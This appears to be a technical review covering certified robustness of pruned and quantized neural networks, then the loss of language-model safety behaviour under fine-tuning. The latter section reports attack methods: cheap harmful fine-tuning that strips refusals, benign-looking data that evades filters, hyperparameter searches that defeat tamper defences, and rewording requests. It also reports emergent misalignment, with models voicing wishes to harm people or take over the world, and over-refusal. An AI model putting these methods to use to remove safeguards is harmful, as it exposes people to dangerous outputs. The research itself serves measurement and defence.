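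In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) improved certified accuracy by pruning in rounds. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their initial values and trained again. In a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for certified robustness, pruning all but 13% of the convolutional weights this way raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 43.0% to 50.1% and ordinary accuracy from 54.1% to 61.0%. Continuing from the trained weights gave worse results than resetting them.

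The size of the gain is uncertain because Li, Chen and colleagues verified only 200 images and reported the best result from the successive rounds. The pruned network also has newly trained weights, so a higher certified accuracy doesn't mean any old certificates survived.

Pruning can make a network easier to verify. IBP multiplies the radius of the input interval by |W|, so setting entries of W to zero narrows the output interval. In the two-weight example, pruning reduces the output radius from 0.015 to 0.0078.

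Pruning also tends to reduce the number of unstable neurons, which are ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative within the allowed set. A verifier must split each one into two cases or replace the ReLU with a looser linear bound. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, the standard bound allows an output of up to 0.5 at input 0, where the true output is 0. Splitting avoids this error, but n unstable neurons can produce 2^n cases.

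Certified accuracy can therefore rise simply because the proofs become easier. Li, Chen and colleagues also pruned a network that had been trained to resist attacks but not to be easy to verify. Its certified accuracy rose from 1.5% to 26.0%, and the average verification time fell from 279 to 73 seconds per image, with a limit of 300. But its ordinary accuracy fell from 82.4% to 56.9%, and its accuracy under attack fell from 68.6% to 49.6%. The pruned network resisted fewer attacks, but the verifier could prove more of the robustness that remained. Stability also limits what a network can compute, since a network whose neurons are all stable is just a linear function on the allowed set.

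Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove a related result for networks that choose actions, such as robot controllers. They bound how much an attacker can reduce the network's reward by altering its observations. The bound multiplies a measure of weight-matrix size across the layers, and setting weights to zero can never increase that measure.

The title overstates the theorem, because a bound can improve while the network becomes more sensitive. Suppose two hidden neurons each copy the input x, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, so an attacker cannot change it. Deleting one output weight lowers the bound from 2 to about 1.41, but makes the output vary with x.

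The theorem also compares the pruned network's performance with and without an attack, so it doesn't include the performance lost to pruning. Pedley and colleagues bound that loss separately by multiplying the size of the deleted weights by the network's sensitivity to weight changes. In three simulated robot tasks, moderate pruning best balanced robustness and performance, raising certified robustness by up to 25% while the controllers kept at least 95% of their original performance.

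## Can a network be trained so that its compressed versions can also be certified?

Rounding or pruning can invalidate a network's certificate, so the compressed network needs its own proof. How the network was trained strongly affects whether a verifier can find one. Several methods train or prune a network so that one particular compressed version is easy to certify. A more recent method, CACTUS, trains a full-size network that engineers can later compress in different ways without retraining. Each compressed version still needs a new proof, but CACTUS makes that proof more likely to succeed.

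### Putting the verifier's bounds into the loss

For an input of class t, the usual training loss of a classifier with scores y is

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(y_i − y_t)),

where the sum covers the wrong classes i. The loss is small when the correct score is far above its rivals. Robust training tries to minimise the largest value of L over all allowed changes to the input, which is usually intractable to compute. Interval bound propagation (IBP) provides an upper bound instead. If u_i is IBP's upper bound on a rival's score and l_t is its lower bound on the correct score, the IBP loss is

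L_IBP = ln(1 + Σ exp(u_i − l_t)).

For the two-weight classifier at (1, 1), the margin is 0.02 and the ordinary loss is 0.683. The worst margin in the square is 0.005, so the IBP loss is slightly higher, at 0.691. Training can reduce the IBP loss by raising the margin or by shrinking the weights, which narrows the output interval because its radius is |W|r.

In deep networks, the pressure to shrink weights becomes excessive. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers widen an interval by a factor of 10 to 100. The bounds soon extend beyond the network's actual range of outputs, and training sacrifices accuracy to narrow them. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds usually leads to lower certified accuracy, apparently because they make the loss harder to minimise.

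Müller and colleagues proposed a compromise called SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions). For each training image, SABR runs an attack to find an altered image with a high loss. It then computes the IBP loss only over a small box around that altered image, inside the allowed region. In one of their experiments, the box was a twentieth as wide as the full region. On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255, SABR reached an ordinary accuracy of 79.24% and a certified accuracy of 62.84%, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP training. At 8/255, SABR had a higher ordinary accuracy than IBP training (52.38% compared with 48.94%), but certified accuracy was almost the same (35.13% compared with 34.97%).

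The SABR loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because a worse input may lie outside the small box. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee that the network is robust, and a separate verifier has to certify the finished network. That verifier also has to be precise. As Müller and colleagues shrank the box, IBP certified fewer and fewer images, while a complete verifier at first certified more.

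Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBench*, retrained the main certified training methods under equal conditions with careful tuning, and almost all of them beat their published results. They concluded that reducing regularization cleverly matters most at large radii. Their results are also a reason to be cautious about new methods that beat older ones by a few points, since the older ones may have been poorly tuned.

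### Training the integer network itself

The methods above train a real-valued network. Lechner and colleagues instead trained 8-bit integer networks with quantization-aware IBP (QA-IBP), which passes intervals through the integer network's own operations, including rounding and clipping, so the resulting bounds hold for the integer network itself.

Training needs gradients, but a rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. QA-IBP uses a common workaround called the straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the network's output but treats rounding as a function with slope 1 when computing gradients.

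Lechner and colleagues also built a complete verifier from the same bounds. It starts with the box of all allowed inputs and checks whether the bounds prove robustness. If they don't, it runs an attack, and if the attack fails too, it cuts the box in half along its widest side and repeats this for each half. An integer network has only finitely many inputs in the box, so the procedure eventually finishes.

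On MNIST, the method certified 95.6% of test images against changes of up to four grey levels per pixel, compared with 53% in earlier work on integer networks. On Fashion-MNIST it certified 59.8%, up from 36%. The earlier results came from smaller networks with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier. Cutting boxes in half reduced the share of undecided Fashion-MNIST images only from 19.23% to 18.51%, which suggests that most of the gain came from training.

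The method failed on CIFAR-10. With strong weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, the network had a certified accuracy of 22.4% but an ordinary accuracy of 30.0%. With weak weight decay, its ordinary accuracy was 83.1% and its certified accuracy was zero. Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to the limited range of integers. The interval bounds reached the limits of that range even when the network's actual values did not. Clipping replaces anything beyond those limits with a constant, so the gradients vanished and training could no longer improve the bounds.

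But rounding can also allow robustness that a real-valued network cannot achieve. Suppose a network must output −1 near the input −2, 1 near 0, and −1 near 2, where "near" means at a distance of less than 1. The neighbourhoods meet at −1 and 1, where the output would have to jump. A real-valued ReLU network cannot jump because it is continuous. An integer network can meet the requirement because it only has to be right at finitely many inputs. Lechner and colleagues proved that a robust integer network always exists for single-number inputs spaced at least twice the neighbourhood radius apart, and they constructed one with five hidden neurons for each integer input it has to cover.

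### Choosing which weights to delete

Most pruning methods delete the smallest weights, regardless of what the network was trained to do. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the robust training loss to choose which weights to delete. It gives each weight of a trained network an importance score, initially proportional to the weight, then holds the weights fixed and trains the scores. At each step it computes the robust loss using only the weights with the largest scores, but updates every score, so a weight it has dropped can return. Finally, it fixes the selection and fine-tunes the remaining weights.

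Sehwag and colleagues tested the pruning method HYDRA on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks. Before pruning, the classifier labeled 51.9% of attacked images correctly. After they removed 99% of its weights, this accuracy fell to 41.7% with HYDRA and 34.1% with ordinary magnitude pruning. These figures only measure accuracy against particular attacks, but HYDRA can also use a certified training loss. With that loss, it found smaller networks with high certified accuracy inside networks that resisted attacks but about which verifiers could prove almost nothing.

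Li and colleagues, whose pruning experiments raised certified accuracy partly by making proofs easier, also designed a penalty for unstable neurons, called NRSLoss. If the input of a ReLU lies between l and u, the product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. The penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u / γ²),

where γ is a scaling factor that the network learns for that neuron. With γ = 1, an input range from −2 to 2 gives a penalty close to 1, while a range from 1 to 2 gives one close to −1. Dividing by γ² makes the penalty weaker for neurons with a large scaling factor, which tend to be more important.

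On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, pruning with this penalty raised certified accuracy from 29.3% to 31.5%, while pruning without it reached 29.8%. At 2/255, certified accuracy was 51.2% with the penalty and 50.1% without it. The test used 200 images, so the differences between pruning with and without the penalty amount to about three images at 8/255 and two at 2/255.

HYDRA and NRSLoss each produce a network for one pruning level, so an engineer who later needs a smaller network has to prune and train again.

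### One network for several compressed versions

CACTUS (Compression Aware Certified Training Using network Sets), the method that Xu and Singh developed, trains the full network and compressed versions of it at the same time. Ideally, training would find weights θ for which the best compressed network at every compression level has a low worst-case loss. There are far too many ways to prune or round a network to search through them all, so CACTUS uses a small set C(θ), which contains the full network and one or more compressed copies. It minimises

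the average, over all networks c in C(θ), of the expected value of max L(c(x′), y),

where the maximum covers all allowed changes x′ of a training input x with label y. CACTUS cannot compute this maximum exactly either. For each network in the set it therefore uses the loss

λ·L_std + (1 − λ)·L_cert,

where L_std is the ordinary loss, L_cert is the SABR loss and λ sets the balance between them.

To train for pruning, the program makes a copy of the current network for each batch of images and removes the copy's smallest weights. The share it removes is drawn at random from between 25% and 75%. It then averages the losses of the full network and the pruned copy, and uses the result to update the weights they share. It selects the weights to remove again for each batch because an update can change which ones are smallest.

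Training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 took 416 minutes, compared with 296 for SABR. Using five pruned copies per batch instead of one increased the time to 1,124 minutes but raised certified accuracy at 70% pruning only from 32.46% to 32.51%.

### Worst-case weight changes as a stand-in for rounding

The same procedure doesn't work directly for quantization, because rounding has no useful gradient. Instead of rounding the weights, CACTUS uses adversarial weight perturbation. It searches for a perturbation Δ*, with no entry larger than η, that makes L_std + L_cert as large as possible, then updates θ to reduce the loss at θ + Δ*.

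Xu and Singh justify it with a theorem. Let q be the step of the rounding grid. If q ≤ η and Δ* is the exact maximiser, the loss at θ + Δ* is at least as large as the loss of the rounded network. Rounding to the nearest grid point moves each weight by at most q/2, so the rounded network is one of the candidates in the search and its loss cannot exceed the maximum. The argument also works for q ≤ 2η, the condition in the paper's appendix.

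The two-weight classifier shows why the maximum must be exact. On a grid of step 0.05, rounding moves each weight by at most 0.025. With η = 0.025, the worst perturbation turns the weights 0.26 and −0.24 into 0.235 and −0.265, which lowers the worst margin from 0.005 to −0.045. Rounding lowers it only to −0.015. But if a search stopped after moving each weight a quarter of the allowed distance, it would find a margin of −0.0075 and underestimate the harm from rounding. In a real network, CACTUS searches over millions of weights with a few gradient steps and cannot determine how close the result is to the maximum.

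Even an exact search wouldn't provide a certificate, because the theorem compares training losses, and the SABR loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. The theorem also implies only that the loss after rounding is no larger than the loss at θ + Δ*, which may itself be large.

The theorem also covers only the rounding of weights. Alsmann and colleagues note that quantizing a trained network typically involves other steps, such as rescaling the weights beforehand. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) similarly notes that the label "4-bit network" doesn't specify the format of intermediate values, the rounding rule or the number of bits available for sums. Each of these can change the output.

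### What the compressed networks achieved

Xu and Singh tested CACTUS mainly on a seven-layer image classifier. After compressing the classifier, they ran the verifier α,β-CROWN from scratch on the compressed network, so each additional bit width or pruning level requires another run.

The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The version of CACTUS in the table was trained for quantization with η = 0.25.

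| Radius | Format | SABR | QA-IBP | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Uncompressed | 79.21% / 62.83% | 71.25% / 58.26% | 75.78% / 60.73% |
| 2/255 | 16-bit | 67.18% / 31.25% | not tested | 74.65% / 58.27% |
| 2/255 | 8-bit | 68.28% / 17.86% | 64.47% / 56.90% | 71.24% / 58.33% |
| 8/255 | Uncompressed | 52.38% / 35.13% | 36.78% / 22.53% | 51.27% / 32.65% |
| 8/255 | 16-bit | 45.35% / 12.11% | not tested | 48.16% / 31.89% |
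| 8/255 | 8-bit | 42.18% / 1.12% | 32.57% / 20.75% | 49.38% / 28.81% |

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, CACTUS has 2.5 percentage points less certified accuracy than SABR before rounding. Rounding to 8 bits lowers CACTUS's certified accuracy by only 3.8 points, while SABR loses almost all of its certified accuracy.

The results depend strongly on η. With η = 0.1, certified accuracy at 8/255 was 36.27% before compression and 16.72% after compression to 8 bits. With η = 0.5, rounding lowered certified accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it was only 28.50% before compression. With η = 1, it was about 15% both before and after compression.

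For pruning, Xu and Singh trained CACTUS by removing the smallest weights across the whole network, then tested it with two pruning methods not used in training. When they removed the smallest 70% of weights in each layer, its certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 34.76% to 32.46%. Removing whole units instead lowered it to 30.41%. SABR's fell from 35.13% to 31.73% when weights were removed and to 22.38% when whole units were, so CACTUS's advantage was much larger in the second case. With 99% of the weights removed, certified accuracy was 8.45% for CACTUS and 5.67% for SABR.

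Training for one kind of compression gives only partial protection against the other. The next table shows certified accuracy at 8/255.

| CACTUS trained for | Uncompressed | 70% pruned | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 34.76% | 32.46% | 21.64% |
| Quantization | 32.65% | 27.94% | 28.81% |
| Both | 31.87% | 31.20% | 27.51% |

The network trained for both comes within about 1.3 points of the specialised network in each compressed column, but loses up to 2.9 points before compression. In the 8-bit column, the network trained only for pruning kept a certified accuracy of 21.64%, even though its training never simulated rounding, while SABR kept 1.12%.

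### How reliable the comparison is

SABR's collapse is the paper's most striking result and the hardest to explain. Converting a weight of ordinary size to a standard 16-bit floating-point format changes it by at most one part in 2,048, yet at 2/255 the 16-bit network was even less accurate than the 8-bit one. The appendix gives general formulas for uniform rounding but doesn't specify how Xu and Singh converted the networks to either format, or whether they also rounded the intermediate values.

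One possible explanation is the uncompressed baseline. Three of the four pairs of SABR accuracies, which cover two datasets at two radii each, are identical to those Müller and colleagues had published, and the fourth differs by at most 0.03 points. Independent training runs would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the uncompressed figures may come from the earlier paper or its released networks. If Xu and Singh trained a different network for the compressed results, part of the apparent loss would come from the difference between the two networks, not from rounding.

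The collapse also does not appear in the other experiments. On TinyImageNet, 8-bit rounding lowered certified accuracy by 2.2 points for SABR and 0.9 for CACTUS, leaving CACTUS ahead by 0.9 points. With ResNet-18, a larger standard design, 8-bit certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 44.78% for CACTUS and 41.23% for SABR. The advantage of one to four points in these experiments seems a better guide to what CACTUS adds than the 28 points on the seven-layer network.

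The perturbation limit, η, is also puzzlingly large. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, the 8-bit grid has a step of about 0.008, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.004. The chosen η of 0.25 is more than 60 times larger. In a layer whose neurons each combine 576 values, changing every weight by 0.25 could shift a sum by 144 times the average size of those values, which would overwhelm almost any network. Either η is measured on some other scale, or the search found perturbations far milder than the true worst case. An η of 0.1 already satisfies the theorem's condition for any layer whose weights span a range of less than 25, but certified accuracy still fell by more than half at that setting, so the theorem explains little of the measured benefit. Training with large weight changes probably helps more generally, by making the network less sensitive to its exact weights.

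In their own experiments with QA-IBP, Lechner and colleagues never certified more than 34.1% of CIFAR-10 images, even at a radius of one grey level, and larger networks didn't help. Xu and Singh, who reproduced the method as a baseline, certified 56.90% at twice that radius. They used a different network design but don't explain how they overcame the vanishing gradients.

The pruning results are closer than Xu and Singh suggest. They name one case in which CACTUS does not have the highest certified accuracy after pruning. In that case, on MNIST at radius 0.1 with 70% of the weights removed, NRSLoss reached 96.21% and CACTUS 96.02%. Their table contains another case, at the same radius with 50% removed, where NRSLoss reached 97.82%, HYDRA 97.21% and CACTUS 97.16%. These comparisons use the better of the two pruning methods for CACTUS. If each method is counted separately, NRSLoss is ahead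 in 7 of 16 comparisons, mostly by less than one point. However, CACTUS needs no further training after pruning, while HYDRA and NRSLoss do.

Some of CACTUS's advantage over SABR is also within the variation between training runs. At 8/255, with 70% of individual weights removed, certified accuracy was 32.46% for CACTUS and 31.73% for SABR. The standard deviations over three runs were 1.08 and 1.24 points, so the difference is weak evidence of an improvement. CACTUS's 8-point lead when whole units were removed is much more convincing.

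The pruning table also contains errors. One SABR entry has a certified accuracy of 95.73% and an ordinary accuracy of 94.85%, which is impossible because every certified image must also be classified correctly. For CACTUS, the four ordinary accuracies after pruning on MNIST are identical at radius 0.1 and radius 0.3, although the unpruned networks differ, so this is probably a copying mistake. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence, though these problems don't show that the method fails.

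Scale is another limit. Judging by its listed layer sizes, the seven-layer network has about 17 million weights on CIFAR-10, nearly all in one layer. For ResNet-18 and TinyImageNet, Xu and Singh had to use an incomplete verifier because complete verification was too slow.

### Work since CACTUS

Two papers on certified training, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), use distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. *SimCert* (2026) addresses a related problem, certifying with a stated probability that a compressed network behaves like the original.

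*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) presents C-SAM, a method designed for pruning that is the closest successor to CACTUS in its aims. He and Chen argue that a network can tolerate small changes to all its weights and still be sensitive to the deletion of a few. The CACTUS results fit this argument, since the network trained with weight perturbations lost 4.7 points when pruned, twice as much as the one trained with pruned copies.

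C-SAM gives each weight or unit a mask value between 0 and 1, initially set according to the size of the trained weights. It adds random noise to the masks and trains them so that the network's predictions stay similar across different noisy masks and when a generative model alters the image, for example by making a face smile more. It then turns the masks into zeros and ones and fine-tunes the remaining weights. He and Chen report that networks with half their weights removed had 8% to 27% higher certified robustness on photographs of faces than the unpruned networks.

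"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in the work on SABR and CACTUS. An image is certified if a randomly chosen alteration leaves its predicted class unchanged with at least a stated probability, so some alterations may still change the class.

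## How much safety behaviour do language models lose in fine-tuning?

Researchers measure how fine-tuning affects a language model's refusals by sending it harmful requests before and after the training and counting how many it answers. The reported losses range from almost none to nearly all of the model's refusals, depending on the training data, the model and the test.

### Harmful and harmless training data

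In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Training on 10 to 100 harmful examples largely removed both models' refusals, even though safety training uses thousands or millions of examples. Ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on them cost less than $0.20. Ten examples with no explicitly toxic content had a similar effect, so a filter that searches training data for harmful text could miss them. Training on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusals, though less.

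*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully according to an automatic classifier. The rate for the same Llama-2 model was 95.2% after training on 100 harmful examples. The table gives the paper's results for newer models.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
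| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| Maths problems | 7.6% | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| Database queries | 18.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% | 45.2% | 33.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Database queries and 100 harmful examples | 96.7% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

The harmless datasets raised the rate by 2 to 29 percentage points. Mixing the harmful examples with database queries did not reduce their effect.

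Harmless data can do much more damage than this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on only 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the attack success rate rose from near zero to 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The refusals in the main analysis came from the researchers' own alignment training, which may be easier to undo than a commercial developer's.

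In experiments like these, the researchers choose the training data. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead audited fine-tuned models that other people had published, comparing each with its original on 15 benchmarks. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, but one of them is the base model from before instruction training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. One derivative lost 14.2 points and another gained 6.2. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B gained an average of 0.7 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 13.5 to a gain of 18.5.

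Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and included some that their makers had deliberately made less safe, so these averages don't estimate the usual loss. The spread is more informative, because it means a buyer can infer little from a model's origin about how safe it still is.

### Searching for the worst case

The damage from fine-tuning also depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. Testing only one combination of settings can greatly underestimate the damage that someone with the weights could cause by trying several. This matters most when judging a defence, which may work only against the settings its designers tried.

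*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore searched for the most damaging fine-tuning settings. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with defences against tampering. Of its nine kinds of tampering, two fine-tune on harmless text, six fine-tune on harmful data, and one manipulates the model's internal values while it runs, without changing its weights. For every pairing of a model with a kind of fine-tuning, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings. The study kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

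StrongREJECT scores the harmfulness of a model's answers, from 0 for a refusal up to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller experiment with harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, so being larger did not protect them.

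A high final score doesn't always mean a large loss. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before any tampering.

The limit on lost ability prevents the search from selecting broken models. Without it, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but may not be capable enough to help anyone carry them out.

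The search also showed that a defence can look effective only because the attack used to test it was weak. Booster is a training method meant to reduce how much a model learns from harmful examples. Against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every model protected with Booster or with TAR-V, a second defence, scored at least 0.82.

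Searching for the most harmful of the acceptable settings is less realistic for harmless fine-tuning, because someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work has no reason to do it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after training on text from books, but each result came from such a search, so 0.35 is closer to an upper estimate of accidental damage than to a typical value.

### Misalignment after narrow training

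A fine-tuned model can continue to refuse harmful requests and still behave worse in other ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, which they called emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A model counted as misaligned if its insecure copy scored significantly lower than its secure copy.

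The researchers ran the experiment with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B were misaligned with both seeds. Three other models were misaligned with only one seed, and seven showed no misalignment.

These figures include only the extra damage from *insecure* code. If training on any code makes a model less aligned, both copies get worse and the comparison leaves out the loss they share. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on secure code lowered the alignment of some models.

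Seven training runs ended in misalignment. In five of them, a version of the model saved earlier in training had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. In the other two, the last version without significant misalignment had learned 75% and 87% of the task. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate versions, so GPT-4o was instead trained at a lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance.

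Stopping fine-tuning early takes little effort and often worked, but a model may still be harmed even if tests find no significant difference. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

Early stopping was also much less useful when the training data contained reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and no version that had learned 90% of the task avoided it. This result was partly to be expected, because the benchmark asks about human safety and the models had been learning to give unsafe advice.

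Much smaller models can suffer broad damage too. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, which accepts both images and text, on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about faces. On 250 unrelated questions about everyday images, its misalignment score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. On 150 text-only prompts, the fine-tuned model scored 41.2. With a smaller adapter, of rank 8, it scored 39.1 with images and 1.2 with text alone, so a text-only safety test would have missed nearly all the damage.

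Gulati and Raval scored only the worst of three answers to each question, so a user would usually see milder behaviour. The image and text tests also contain different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Their score of 39.12 ± 1.51 for a training set with only 10% harmful data needs checking, because it is identical to the rank-8 result and may be a copying error.

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that emergent misalignment requires a model above a certain size, because training on insecure code produced it consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights. The results for medical advice and faces indicate that any such threshold depends on the data. Training on openly harmful answers can misalign a model with 4 billion weights, while training on insecure code, which is less obviously harmful to people, often leaves even large models unaffected.

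### Further training for reasoning

Developers often continue to train a model after teaching it to refuse harmful requests, for instance to improve its reasoning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) studied how this further training affects safety in OLMo 3, a family of models with published intermediate versions. The study measured the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from the AILuminate benchmark.

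The base model's unsafe rate was 35.4%. The first stage of fine-tuning reduced it to 4.8% in the Instruct branch and 13.8% in the Think branch, which writes out its reasoning before answering. After two more stages, the rates were 9.8% and 15.3%. The Instruct branch's rate therefore roughly doubled during the developer's own training, with no attacker or outside customer involved. The branches used different data and training objectives, so reasoning may not explain the gap between them.

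A model's safety can also change while its weights stay the same. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model that lets users switch reasoning on or off, and all four gave more unsafe answers with reasoning on. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the model with 1.7 billion weights and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the one with 8 billion, though the second increase could be chance. A safety test run with reasoning off is therefore weak evidence about the same weights with reasoning on.

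### How the choice of test changes the result

Refusal rates are the most common measure of safety behaviour, but they can miss large changes. GPT-4o refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT after training on insecure code, compared with 99.0% for a copy trained on secure code. On Schreiber and Goldstein's own benchmark, the insecure-code model had an alignment score of 77.0%, compared with 90.4% for the secure-code copy.

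A model can also appear safer because it refuses too much. One published model in Han and Takahashi's audit, a version of Qwen3-1.7B for calling software functions, scored 18.5 points higher on safety than the original, but its refusal rate for harmless requests was also 29.7 percentage points higher.

Weak models can also look safer than they are because they answer harmful requests poorly. In TamperBench, a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion weights had an average harm score of 0.76 after malicious tampering, while the version with 8 billion weights scored 0.84. Both refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

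Missing answers create a similar problem. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, even though an unfinished answer isn't a refusal.

The wording of the requests matters even more. Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles without changing their intent. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of the requests rewritten in the most effective style. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of prompts may therefore show only that the model refuses requests worded that way.

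Most of these studies use a language model as the judge, and different judges give different scores. Hossain and colleagues used two judges, GPT-4o mini with written criteria and a smaller model trained to predict such scores. After malicious tampering, the average harm score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.85 with GPT-4o mini and 0.76 with the smaller model. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 0.76 and 0.62. The main patterns were the same with both judges, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than absolute scores or comparisons between studies.

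Even repeating a test can change its result. Latif and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model twice with the same recorded settings, always choosing the most likely next token, which should have kept the answers the same. The model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original model's in one test and 5.5 points lower in the other. Rounding differences between runs might explain the discrepancy. For their main results, they sampled eight answers per prompt and calculated the statistical uncertainty.

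### Repair and retesting

Several groups have tried to restore safety behaviour after fine-tuning. Zhang, He and colleagues took models that fine-tuning had made less safe and trained them for ten passes on a single example, a harmful request paired with a refusal. An algorithm chose the example from 256 candidates.

This reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate to zero for every dataset in the table above. The rates for Mistral-7B fell to between 16% and 19%, and those for Qwen2.5-7B to about 10%, slightly below each model's starting rate. Performance on the new tasks barely changed. GPT-4.1's rate had risen from 0% to 12.4% after training on database queries. It also returned to 0%, although OpenAI's service required at least ten examples.

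The drop in attack success rate depended on which refusal was used as the example. General refusals reduced a Llama-2 model's rate from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware reduced it to 16.4%.

These results suggest that fine-tuning often suppresses refusals without erasing what the model needs to produce them. They don't show that the repaired model is as safe as the original, because the measured recovery is in refusals, and a model can refuse normally while being misaligned in other ways. The main utility tests cover knowledge, conversation and the new tasks but not harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could miss an increase in unnecessary refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues leave attacks adapted to the repair for future work.

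Other repairs have been less complete. Gulati and Raval reduced misalignment in their image model by training it on harmless answers and by adjusting its internal values as it ran, but neither method removed it entirely. Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B using 30 prompts and a reward for safe and helpful answers. Its unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while its accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. But they trained one model with one random seed, and they used the same judge model for the training rewards and the final test.

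Instead of retraining, Han and Takahashi calculated a small change to the weights from the original model and added it to its published derivatives. Safety scores in the Llama group rose by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss, so the patched models scored above the original on average. In the Qwen group, safety gains came with sharper trade-offs against unnecessary refusals and general ability. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch resists attackers who adapt to it.

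Trying to repair a model's safety behaviour can also make it less safe. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, used public datasets of human preferences to realign models after deliberate misalignment. They tested the models on 1,900 unsafe questions and took the majority verdict of three automatic judges, which had an agreement of 0.84 with human labels. Their most effective repair method usually made Llama-3.1-8B safer but reduced its general ability. Gemma-2-9B had resisted most attempts to misalign it, but some repair methods made it less safe.

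These results may differ from the single-example results because a dataset of preferred and rejected answers teaches more than plain refusal. The two studies also used different attacks and tests, so they don't establish which kind of repair is better.

Repairing a model changes its weights again, so it needs new tests. Repeating only the requests that exposed the damage would miss new refusals of harmless requests, misconduct on unrelated subjects, and failures with images or with reasoning switched on. The model also needs retesting after any later fine-tuning. When Zhang, Li and colleagues alternated misalignment and repair over several rounds, the models lost general ability, and earlier rounds affected how well later ones worked.

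## Why does harmless training data weaken safety behaviour, and can constrained updates prevent it?

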